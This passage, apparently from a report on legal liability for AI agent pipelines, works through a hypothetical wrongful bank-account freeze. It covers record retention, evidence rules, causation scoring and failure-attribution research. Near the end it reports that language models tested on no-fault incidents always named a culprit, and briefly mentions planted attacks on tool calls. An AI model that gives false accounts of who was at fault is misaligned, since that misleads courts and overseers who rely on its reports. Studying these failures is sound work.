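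Her lawyer could argue that a firm expecting about one false match a day always anticipates a lawsuit. That seems fair, but courts usually look for a more specific threat than the general risk of being sued. The CFPB's three-year rule would not settle whether the firm had to preserve the records for her lawsuit either. The committee that drafted Rule 37(e) commented in 2015 that a separate legal duty to keep records does not necessarily create a duty to preserve them for a particular lawsuit. The regulator might penalize Collections for deleting the records early, but the woman would still not have her evidence.

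Deleting records early can hurt defendants, though. Without them, Collections would struggle to prove its reasonable-procedures defense under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act. A company that doesn't have to prove anything, such as Holdings, has a stronger incentive to keep few records.

### The EU's presumption against a silent defendant

The European Union's Product Liability Directive instead lets a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would help anyone facing 36,000 records from a single day. Many European countries have nothing like American discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must hand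 over relevant material, so this is a bigger change there than it would be in the United States.

If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, whatever the motive, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the product is defective and such a defect typically causes that kind of damage, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove a defect or a causal link, the court presumes it if she can show that it is likely. Defendants may rebut all these presumptions.

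The outcome is less clear when a firm deleted its logs before anyone sued. Evidence that no longer exists is arguably not at the defendant's disposal, so a firm that routinely deletes its logs could escape the presumption in Europe much as it escapes Rule 37(e) in America. The claimant might do better with another part of the Directive, which presumes a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. Once Article 12 applies, that presumption might cover a vendor whose high-risk system had no logging function at all, but probably not one whose system kept logs for six months and then erased them.

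These presumptions also mainly concern manufacturers. If Harbour were in Europe, they could help a claimant whose injury is covered by the Directive sue vendor B, but they would not help show that Collections had paid for too little checking.

### Tesla's missing crash data

In *Benavides v Tesla*, Tesla denied having records that it did have. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

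Tesla repeatedly denied having key evidence from the crash. According to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*, the claimants hired a forensic data expert who found it, and Tesla then said it had made an honest mistake. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks the award down into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

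Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting the company on 9 July, lists the appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed their own brief the same day, asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages.

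The jury's award was for the crash, not the missing data, so the verdict does not show how much the data affected the outcome. But the case does show how much a claimant may depend on finding a second source. An expert can examine a wrecked car, but the woman in the Harbour case has only her bank's letter and the court papers. Every other record is on computers that belong to possible defendants. If Collections denied having kept the approval records, she would need vendor B's copies, or the outside witness's hashes, to show that the records had existed.

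### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

A New York copyright case raised the opposite problem, a court ordering a company to keep too much. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles to train its models. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including those it would normally delete. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* treats the order as an example of the tension between open AI systems and data privacy. The news site TechRound reports that the duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an order Wang signed in October.

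The parties then fought over how many logs OpenAI had to hand over. The Times originally wanted 120 million, according to The Decoder (2025), and OpenAI offered 20 million, which it said would take about 12 weeks to anonymize. OpenAI later objected to producing even those in full, arguing that 99.99% of them were irrelevant. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to hand over all 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk when the logs were anonymous and a protective order was in place. A protective order limits who may see disclosed material and what they may do with it.

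OpenAI had proposed searching the logs itself and producing only the conversations that involved the publishers. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected this and that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her rulings in January 2026. Caution about such searches seems justified, because OpenAI's first search for relevant transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation found only about 30% of the activity. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against copying protected text. She put off deciding whether to impose sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

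The woman could also reasonably ask for a large sample. To show that nobody was really checking the matches, she needs the times and outcomes of all 900 approvals that day, because her own record cannot show how often the employee said no. She does not need the other debtors' names, and Collections could remove them from 900 short records in much less than 12 weeks, particularly if it had stored names separately from the start.

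### Privacy, trade secrets and privilege

European data protection law requires firms to delete personal data they no longer need, but lets them keep what they need for legal claims. A written retention period based on the time limits for suing is easier to defend under that law than keeping everything in case it proves useful. In the United States, a court weighs the value of the evidence against the burden of producing it, and can order a firm to remove names before handing the evidence over.

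Separate encryption keys make disclosure and deletion more precise. Suppose Collections encrypts each debtor's records with a different key. To answer the woman's request, it releases only the key to file 4471. When the retention period ends, it destroys the key, which makes every copy of those records, including forgotten backups, unreadable. As long as the hash chain uses the encrypted version of each record, anyone can still check the chain after the key is destroyed.

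The keys could also separate ordinary business use of the records from their use in litigation. Collections would hold the keys until three years after its last collection activity, when the CFPB duty ends. It would then pass them to an outside key holder, which would release them only under a court order and destroy them after ten years. This would protect most debtors from casual snooping without depriving a late claimant of evidence. But destroying a key amounts to destroying the record, so the key holder must also be able to halt the scheduled destruction after a complaint.

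Vendor B would probably object that its matching rules and instructions are trade secrets. Courts do not usually let a party withhold relevant evidence entirely for this reason. They can restrict the material to the other side's lawyers and independent experts, or close part of a hearing to the public. The Product Liability Directive gives European judges similar powers. A confidentiality clause in vendor B's contract with Collections would not override an American court order, but it might require Collections to warn vendor B before complying, so that vendor B could ask for protection.

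Privilege is a stronger barrier. US law protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, and gives separate, weaker protection to documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation. Neither covers an ordinary business record, so emailing the log of file 4471 to a lawyer does not make the log privileged, although the lawyer's analysis of it is.

Reports written after an incident are only sometimes protected from disclosure. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, even though the bank's outside lawyers had arranged for it, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the threat of litigation. If Harbour's lawyers commission a review of the false match, the woman may never see it. She should still be able to see what it examined, which is a good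 reason to record the facts in the log at the time instead of leaving them for a later report. A large log may also contain a few messages to lawyers, and a federal court can order in advance that disclosing them by mistake does not waive the privilege.

### Getting the record admitted in a US court

Before a jury can see a log, the party offering it has to authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence for a jury to find that the log is what the party says it is. One method, in Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe the system that produced the log and show that it gives accurate results. State courts have their own rules, though many are similar.

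Critics say that this method confuses whether a record is genuine with whether it is accurate, since a genuine printout from a faulty machine is still genuine. An October 2025 memo to the federal committee on evidence rules about repealing Rule 901(b)(9) warned that repeal might make it harder to authenticate simple machine records. Because of that warning, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, examines how federal courts used the rule between January 2020 and April 2026.

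A party can often avoid calling a witness for this stage. Under Rule 902(13), it can submit a written certificate from a qualified person that an electronic system produced the record and gives accurate results. Under Rule 902(14), it can submit a certificate that a copy matches the original data, which a technician normally establishes by comparing their hashes. The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge either certificate. At Harbour, an engineer who understands the recorder would sign the first certificate, and whoever copied the files for the lawsuit would sign the second. Neither would show that the matching agent picked the right person or resolve a hearsay objection.

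Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts, and courts exclude it unless an exception applies. The federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts. In *United States v Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court considered a Google Earth image with a marker showing where border agents had arrested the defendant. The court held that a marker the program had placed automatically from GPS coordinates was not hearsay, because no person had made the assertion. A marker that someone had placed and labeled by hand would have been hearsay.

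By the same reasoning, the match that vendor B's agent returned is not hearsay. Besides, the woman would be offering it only to show what the agent had done, not to prove that she was the debtor. The debtor's date of birth in file 4471 needs more care because a person typed it in. She can use it to show what information the agent received, but it is hearsay if she offers it to prove when the real debtor was born.

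The employee's approval may also count as a human statement. The woman can use it against Collections, because an employee's statement about a matter within the job is not hearsay when a claimant offers it against the employer. To use it against Holdings or vendor B, she would probably need the business records exception in Rule 803(6). This covers a record made at or near the time of the event, from information supplied by someone with knowledge, if the business regularly made and kept such records. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that it is untrustworthy, and an unexplained gap or a broken hash chain would help them do so.

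The business records exception would not usually cover an explanation prepared for the lawsuit. In *Palmer v Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to let a railroad use its engineer's statement about a crossing accident, because the railroad's business was running trains, not preparing for litigation. If Collections asked its staff to write up the false match after the woman complained, a judge would have similar doubts. The hearsay rule would not apply to a write-up by an agent, because no person would have made the statement, but the write-up could be even less reliable.

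An expert's opinion must satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient data, reliable methods and a reliable application of them. A party can avoid that test by offering a program's conclusion without an expert. That gap was one reason for proposed Rule 707. The rule, as given in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would apply the same test to machine-generated evidence that would have to meet Rule 702 if it came from a witness. It would exempt the output of basic scientific instruments.

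The proposal has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Many comments were critical, and Lexvisio (2026) summarizes their complaints that the draft was too broad, premature or likely to cause lengthy side disputes. The committee declined to advance it in May 2026. In June its parent committee sent the proposal back for further study together with the separate problem of deepfakes, according to the law firm Proskauer. The evidence committee scheduled a session with technical experts for 15 October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away.

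The delay should make little difference to most of Harbour's records. An entry showing that someone clicked "approve" at 11:15:22 is not an expert opinion, so Rule 707 probably would not have covered it. The rule would have mattered if vendor B had offered its agent's confidence score, say 96%, to prove that the match was reasonable. Without Rule 707, the woman's lawyer would have to argue that the score is not properly authenticated or that it is more misleading than useful. Judges can exclude the score on those grounds, but they may not all rule the same way.

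### The English presumption and the Horizon cases

English courts assume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Prosecutors in criminal cases previously had to prove that a computer, including one in a breathalyzer or cash register, had been operating properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, and SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the present approach to that repeal.

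It also contributed to one of England's worst miscarriages of justice. The Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, reported money missing from local branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, the people who ran those branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting, according to Mayer Brown (2025). There had been 90 such convictions in the previous 11 years. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, could alter branch accounts remotely. In May 2024 Parliament passed an act to quash the convictions.

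A defendant can overcome the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. Lawyers for one subpostmaster, Seema Misra, repeatedly asked for more Horizon data before her trial in 2010. The court sent her to prison while she was pregnant, and the Court of Appeal did not quash her conviction until 2021. By then it was clear that the Post Office had failed to disclose known problems with the system.

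The UK government opened a review in January 2025. Its press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, acknowledged that the scandal had proved the presumption flawed. Its call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), invited views on changing the presumption in criminal cases. The official page lists the call as closed and notes that the government that published it left office in 2026. The presumption has not been replaced.

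In an English version of the Harbour case, the presumption could help either side. The woman could rely on the recorded 20 seconds without proving that the approval software's clock was right. But Collections could start by presuming that the matching agent had worked properly, and she would have to find evidence of a fault in records that Collections and vendor B held. "Working properly" is also a poor test for software that everyone expects to make some errors. A court would learn more by asking how often such agents pick the wrong person and whether the record in question shows signs of that mistake.

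The American certificates avoid the worst of this because someone has to sign a statement about the system and may have to defend it. The certificates would be more useful if the engineer also listed the system's known faults and any changes made to it around the date in question. The rules do not require such a list, but if the Post Office had had to sign one, it would have been harder for it to stay silent about Horizon's bugs.

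### A retention and certification checklist for Harbour

Collections should name one person to switch off automatic deletion on the day a complaint arrives. That person should also tell Holdings and both vendors to preserve their records, and log when each of them received the message. Because Collections may not survive a large judgment, it should pay for the outside copy in advance, under a contract that continues if the company closes. The ten-year periods below are a cautious choice for Harbour, longer than US law requires.

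| Record | How long to keep it | What to prepare for court |
|---|---|---|
| Agent records for each filing, with an image of the approval screen | Ten years, with the keys in outside hands once three years have passed since the last collection activity | An engineer's certificate under Rule 902(13), with known faults, and a records manager's certificate under Rule 803(6) |
| Model versions, settings, instructions and matching rules | As long as the records of any filing that used them | A certificate from the vendor or employee who controlled each version |
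| Vendors' copies of each handoff | Ten years, under a contract that gives Collections access | A separate certificate from each vendor for its own copy |
| Budgets, daily targets, staffing plans, contracts and the ledger of nightly transfers | Ten years, at both Collections and Holdings | A Rule 803(6) certificate from each company |
| Complaints, error reports and warnings from staff | Ten years | A Rule 803(6) certificate, and a list of who read each item and when |
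| Root hashes and timestamps | Longer than the records they protect | A statement from the outside witness of when each hash arrived |
| Encryption keys | As long as the records they open, or longer if a lawsuit begins | A log of who used, transferred or destroyed each key |
| Copies made for a lawsuit | Until the last appeal ends | A certificate under Rule 902(14) from the person who made the copy, with both hashes |

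## Working out from the record who caused the harm

Even a complete and authentic record of the Harbour filing does not settle what caused the harm. The four linked records trace the wrong name to vendor B's matching agent and a rule that accepted a match on name and city alone. They do not show what would have happened if someone had acted differently, which a court usually has to decide before it can find causation.

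Courts usually begin with the but-for test, in which they ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The agent would have rejected the woman as a match if the matching rule had required the dates of birth to agree, so the choice of a rule without that requirement was a but-for cause of the freeze. The employee's quick approval probably wasn't a but-for cause, because the screen showed no dates of birth and the employee couldn't have compared them even with more time.

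Answers like these depend on how an expert thinks the work should have gone, and experts disagree about that. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked the faulty steps in 289 logs and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, but another would accept starting with code. At Harbour, an expert who thinks a matching agent should never return a conflicting date would blame vendor B, while one who thinks customers are responsible for their own settings would blame whoever chose the rule.

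### Scoring several causes at once

The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. If Collections had run two matching agents, the orchestrator had filed whenever either found a match, and both had wrongly picked the woman, then without one agent's mistake the other's would still have led to the filing. Under a strict but-for test, neither mistake caused the freeze. Courts avoid that result by treating each sufficient cause as a cause. The traditional example is two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have destroyed it.

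Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a factor's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor. A factor that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning voters scores 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result by switching. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6.

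If the approval screen in Harbour had shown both dates of birth and the orchestrator had been supposed to compare them, the matching agent, the orchestrator's check and the human reviewer could each have stopped the filing. Correcting any one of them would have been enough, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If two matching agents had each made a mistake that was enough to cause the filing, one agent's mistake would be decisive only if the other's were removed, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2.

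| Situation | Other changes needed (k) | Score for each | Total of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The match, the orchestrator's check and the reviewer could each have stopped the filing | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Two matching agents each sufficed | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Eleven voters in an 11–0 election | 5 | 1/6 | About 1.83 |

These scores are not shares of damages. If they were, the three parties in the first row would together owe $540,000, three times the woman's $180,000 loss. The two halves in the second row add up to one, but the voters' scores do not. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, points out that the score "does not act like probability at all" and accepts that the definition is naive. The score might make more sense, for instance, if it halved with each extra change needed. It also ignores fault, so an orchestrator that followed its instructions perfectly could still score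 1.

The result also depends on which variables the analyst includes. Halpern notes that smoking can never come out as a cause in a model of lung cancer that has no variable for it. Similarly, a model built only from Harbour's agent logs would have no variable for the target of 900 filings a day, so Holdings would score 0 whatever it had done. Halpern thinks the right argument to have is about which model best fits the facts.

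Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure, the degree of blame, to account for what someone knew. It is the person's average responsibility score across the situations they thought possible beforehand, weighted by how likely each seemed. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and none of them knows which one has the only live bullets. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility score of 1 and the others score 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

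This measure helps to distinguish the blame of Harbour's employee from that of the people who designed the process. If the employee believed that the matching agent was right 99.9% of the time, the employee's degree of blame for approving one filing would be at most 0.001. The chance of at least one wrong match among that day's 900 filings was 1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or about 59%. If a manager removed a reliable date check from those filings, and no other check would have caught a wrong match, the manager's degree of blame for at least one wrongful freeze would be about 0.59. Chockler and Halpern add that a lawyer could argue for basing the degree of blame on what a person should have known, which would matter if the manager had never asked about the error rate.

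### Dividing the loss between firms

In many American states, a jury gives each responsible party a percentage of the fault. It can consider how careless each party was and how that party's conduct contributed to the harm. The state's rule then determines how much the claimant can collect from each defendant. Under joint and several liability, she can recover the whole loss from any liable defendant, which can then seek contribution from the others. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage.

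Suppose a jury finds Collections 60% at fault, vendor B 30% and vendor A 10%, and Collections can pay only $70,000 of the woman's $180,000 in damages. Under joint and several liability, she could recover the remaining $110,000 from vendor B. Under several liability, Collections would owe $108,000, vendor B $54,000 and vendor A $18,000, and she would be left $38,000 short because Collections couldn't pay its full share. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses like hers, while Florida has largely abolished it. Texas generally applies it only to a defendant that is more than 50% responsible, so vendor B would again owe $54,000.

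Srinivasan argues that established doctrines are harder to apply when agents from different companies choose one another during a task. For joint liability, Srinivasan says, a claimant needs a record of every handoff to identify each developer's contribution, and without one a court has no basis for dividing fault. This claim is too strong for a single loss in a state with joint and several liability. The woman would have to prove that vendor B wrongfully contributed to the freeze, but not by how much. The defendants could dispute their shares among themselves.

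Courts have sometimes required defendants to prove that they did not cause the harm. In *Summers v Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove who had fired it, so the California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not. The rule applied because both hunters had been careless. If either vendor A or vendor B garbled the debtor's date of birth and the other did nothing wrong, *Summers* would not help the woman, and she would need the handoff records to show which vendor was responsible. Srinivasan's argument is strongest in that situation and in states where each defendant pays only its own share of the damages.

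Under the component-parts doctrine in product liability law, a firm that supplies a part for another firm's product is generally liable if the part was itself defective, or if the supplier substantially took part in a design that made the finished product defective. Srinivasan objects that the doctrine assumes someone chose the parts in advance. If vendor A's orchestrator picked vendor B's agent during a task, a court would have to decide whether vendor A had "assembled" a combination that nobody at vendor A had ever seen. This difficulty arises only when the defect lies in the combination. If vendor B's agent ignored dates of birth whichever orchestrator called it, a court could examine the agent alone.

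The doctrine would rarely help with a frozen bank account, because American product liability law generally excludes purely financial loss. Many states also restrict negligence claims for such losses, so the woman might lose against the vendors before a court considered each party's percentage of fault. A worker injured by a warehouse robot would not face that obstacle.

Srinivasan's third concern is that *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes employers vicariously liable, requires a principal who authorized the specific act, and that the chain of authority breaks when agents delegate across companies. But employers can be liable even for acts they have forbidden, as the London bus case showed. The greater difficulty is proving the relationship, since Collections might not know which firms' agents had worked for it. When several companies are involved, California's AB 316 as worded denies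 the autonomy defense to all of them, although Srinivasan says it fails to specify which one loses it.

Srinivasan proposes a presumption that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. This would give a victim an obvious company to sue. At Harbour that would be vendor A, even though its orchestrator copied the debtor's details correctly. Vendor A could rebut the presumption with its signed copy of the handoff, so the rule would give it a good reason to keep one.

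### Asking a language model to find the faulty step

Finding the causes of harm by reading a long record by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. Their main benchmark, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the earliest step whose error caused each failure, and the model has to identify that step and the agent that took it.

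*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that the best of the original methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.3% and 50.0% for a newer program, DuoTrace. DuoTrace learns what successful runs look like and selects the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed run. A language model then examines those steps and the ones directly connected to them.

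Newer models also do better without such help. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked several models to find the error. On the benchmark's shorter runs, which average nine steps, GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step 52.4% of the time. On the longer runs, which average 29 steps, Opus 4.8 did best, finding the right step 39.3% of the time. Judging by these percentages, the test appears to have used only about half of the benchmark's cases, so its results are not directly comparable with DuoTrace's.

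A tool that finds the right step half the time could help the woman's lawyer decide where to look first. It would be poor proof of causation, and a higher score might not make it much better proof. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators replayed the start of a successful run exactly and then inserted an error. In one group of 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error, so a program could find 99.7% of the errors by picking the last step with any reasoning.

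Xu and Gao trained four models on the correct answers from that group, and all of them scored at least 99.7%. When they added ordinary reasoning after the error, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. A court that heard only the original scores would have badly overestimated the models. An expert who relies on such a tool should therefore have to show that it compares steps, for example by testing it on runs without the telltale sign.

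In and colleagues think scores on Who&When are low partly because it counts only one answer as right. They found that models asked several times could identify many of the steps that different experts had chosen. That would help an engineer who wants a list of things to fix, and it could help a court see that one expert's account is incomplete. But the court would still have to choose between the explanations. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that no one can tell from reading a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely happened alongside it. They want researchers to change the suspected cause and run the task again.

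### Checking the evidence before assigning causes

Du and Chen's Audita system combines that kind of test with a check on the evidence. Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. Audita sorts the messages into certified, suspect and missing, and uses only the certified ones to calculate responsibility. If messages are missing, it reports a range of possible scores instead of a single score.

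Audita then discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, such as a filing that the court's system rejected. It grades the remaining causes with a version of the 1/(k+1) formula and reruns the task without each one in turn to confirm that the result changes. It reports whether each party had a duty, whether the party breached it, whether the breach changed the outcome and how much harm followed. At Harbour, Audita could find that the hurried approval breached a duty but did not change the outcome, and that the orchestrator's accurate request contributed to the harm even though it breached no duty.

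In one test, groups of agents solved school mathematics problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen planted faults and measured the total difference between the reported responsibility scores and the correct ones. This error averaged 0.589 for an ordinary language model and 0.159 for the version of Audita that did not see the correct mathematical answers. In at least 95% of the failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, so naming only one agent would have missed the other.

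Du and Chen also built CulpaBench, a set of simulated incidents based on 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita gave the correct scores in every type of incident. In 300 incidents where nobody was at fault, it assigned no blame, while language models always named someone even though the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE". Forged messages did not change Audita's findings, but when Du and Chen removed the signatures, the same forgeries made an innocent party look responsible in all 450 trials.

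The perfect scores show only that Audita applies its own definition of responsibility accurately, because the test's correct answers came from that same definition. They don't show that a court would agree. On Who&When, whose runs nobody can repeat, a reduced version of Audita found the right agent in 40.8% of cases and the right step in 32.1%, roughly as well as an ordinary language model. Its advantage therefore depends on being able to rerun the task.

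Audita's findings also depend on the list of duties it is given. When Du and Chen changed the list but kept the facts the same, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. If Collections wrote the list, it could leave out any duty to compare dates of birth. Audita also doesn't account for influence outside the recorded messages. At Harbour, that could include an email from Holdings about the daily target, so the report might clear the agents and miss Holdings' role in setting their pace. Du and Chen describe the output as evidence for courts, not a division of legal liability.

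### Running the pipeline again with one change

To test the matching rule at Harbour, an expert would restore the pipeline to its state just before 10:42, replace the loose rule with one that compares dates of birth, and let the software continue. If the agent no longer picked the woman, the expert would have direct evidence that the rule mattered. The expert could not rerun the employee's decision, so the best substitute would probably be to examine other filings, especially any in which the employee had seen two conflicting dates.

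Restoring the earlier state is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state at 24 points in test runs, restored five copies of each and compared them with the original runs. The test software used no language model, but its tools sometimes failed at random. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when the tool-failure rate was 5%, and in 20 cases when it was 20%.

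The saved state had left out the software's position in its sequence of random numbers, so each copy started at the beginning, while the original had been partway through. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, all 24 cases matched. The final result of the task had been the same throughout, so checking only the result would not have exposed the mistake. An expert should therefore first replay the case unchanged and compare every step with the original log.

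Language models add more randomness. Du and Chen say an exact replay requires the same model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior), the same random settings, and processing one request at a time, since processing several together can slightly change the arithmetic. A customer that uses a model on another company's servers usually can't control all of these conditions, so the expert would have to run each version many times and compare the results.

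For example, suppose the matching agent picks the woman in 90% of runs with the loose rule and 5% with the strict one. The probability that the strict rule would have prevented the actual mistake is then at least:

(0.90 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 94%

That would easily meet the usual civil standard, under which a claimant must show that something is more likely than not. If the figures were 30% and 20%, the same calculation would give a minimum probability of only 33%, and she would need other evidence. Both calculations assume that the reruns reproduce the original conditions.

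The model may no longer be available by the time of a trial, because AI companies regularly withdraw older models. A replacement might make the match differently, so rerunning the case on it would give only weak evidence about the original. Collections could avoid the problem by using a model whose weights it can download and keep. If it uses a hosted model, its contract could require the vendor to preserve the weights for as long as the records are kept and to make the weights available to a court's expert.

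### Mapping human choices with an Operational Agency Graph

A successful replay could establish that the loose rule caused the freeze, but a jury would still have to decide how much of the fault belongs to each person or company behind it. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a method for tracing and dividing that responsibility. The method would use three features of an AI system as substitutes for what courts look for in people. The system's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care.

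An Operational Agency Graph would place these features in a map of how people, companies and AI systems influenced one another. Its purpose is to trace an AI system's behavior to the human choices that shaped it. Mukherjee and Chang apply the method to cases including a self-driving car collision, a biased hiring system and price-fixing by algorithms. They do not propose making AI a legal person.

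At Harbour, the graph might connect Holdings' daily target to the loose matching rule, the rule to the wrong match, and the match to the filing. Vendor B's warnings about likely errors would be relevant to foresight, and the missing date check would be relevant to the standard of care. The graph could help a jury by showing the budget and staffing plan alongside the agents' actions. The safety design is probably the most useful of the three features because it reflects what particular people built, bought or switched off.

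The substitute for intent is more doubtful. An agent that keeps trying to file cases may be pursuing the goal its developer set, which doesn't show that anyone at Collections acted with malice. The graph alone also isn't enough to set the percentages of fault. Two experts could draw the same arrows, yet one could assign Holdings 20% of the fault and the other 60%, depending on how seriously each took its decision to budget for one approver.

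Mukherjee and Chang may also overstate how far an agent's autonomy protects the people involved from liability. In their example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. They argue that the request was too general to make the user liable. That is plausible for someone who asked once and had no reason to expect copying, but much less convincing for a company like Collections, which ran the same pipeline every day, chose its settings and could have stopped it. A court could find such a company negligent under ordinary negligence principles, as the Canadian tribunal did with Air Canada, and use the graph only to organize the evidence.

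## Testing the record with mock claims

All of these ways of finding a cause need records that may be missing. Collections, an outside auditor, or an insurer setting the premium can look for the gaps before anyone sues.

### Scoring the chain of responsibility

In "Auditable Agents", Nian and colleagues define two scores for tracing responsibility. Attribution Completeness (AC) is the share of relevant actions for which the records reveal the whole chain, from the program or person that acted back to whoever started the work. Attribution Chain Depth (ACD) is the average number of chain members that an investigator can recover, counting back from the action and stopping at the first gap:

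AC = actions with a fully recovered chain ÷ all relevant actions

ACD = total chain members recovered ÷ all relevant actions

The table gives both scores for the four main actions on file 4471, first with full records and then without the records of the orchestrator's handoffs.

| Action | True chain | Members recovered, full records | Members recovered, no handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search request | Orchestrator, Collections | 2 | 2 |
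| Match | Matching agent, orchestrator, Collections | 3 | 1 |
| Approval | Employee, Collections | 2 | 2 |
| Filing | Filing tool, orchestrator, Collections | 3 | 1 |
| AC | | 4/4 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| ACD | | 10/4 = 2.5 | 6/4 = 1.5 |

A depth of 1.5 means little without the true average, which is 2.5. Both scores also depend on where the tester thinks the chain begins. If Holdings ordered the filings, every true chain has one more member, and the full records that scored 1 for completeness score 0. A company that grades itself therefore has a reason to treat Collections as the start of the chain.

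Nian and colleagues did not calculate either score for a real system or say how high a score should be. They did use their own tool to scan six open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security warnings, 44% of them critical. They treat these as indirect evidence that the projects are not ready for an audit, because a program that accepts unchecked input is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. The count may include many false alarms. When they scanned another project, OpenClaw, with a later version of the tool, the tool's automatic filter dismissed 615 of 680 warnings as likely false alarms.

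Their tests of Aegis, the program that checks tool calls before they run, are more encouraging. It blocked all 48 planted attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But its delegation records are incomplete, so it would score poorly on completeness in a pipeline like Harbour's.

### What companies report about themselves

Only 28% of organizations can reliably trace their agents' actions to a human or system in every environment where the agents run, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). Another 46% can do so in some environments, 9% cannot in any, and 16% are unsure.

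Strata, which sells identity software, says the 28% can trace actions to a "human sponsor", and Surapani and colleagues repeat that wording. But "a human or system" is a looser standard. A firm that could trace a filing only to "the orchestrator" might have answered yes, even though an orchestrator is software and can't be sued. So fewer than 28% may always be able to trace actions to a human sponsor.

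Strata paid for the survey and helped write the questions, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2026). Strata benefits when companies think they have a tracing problem. The survey collected 285 online responses from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about five percentage points.

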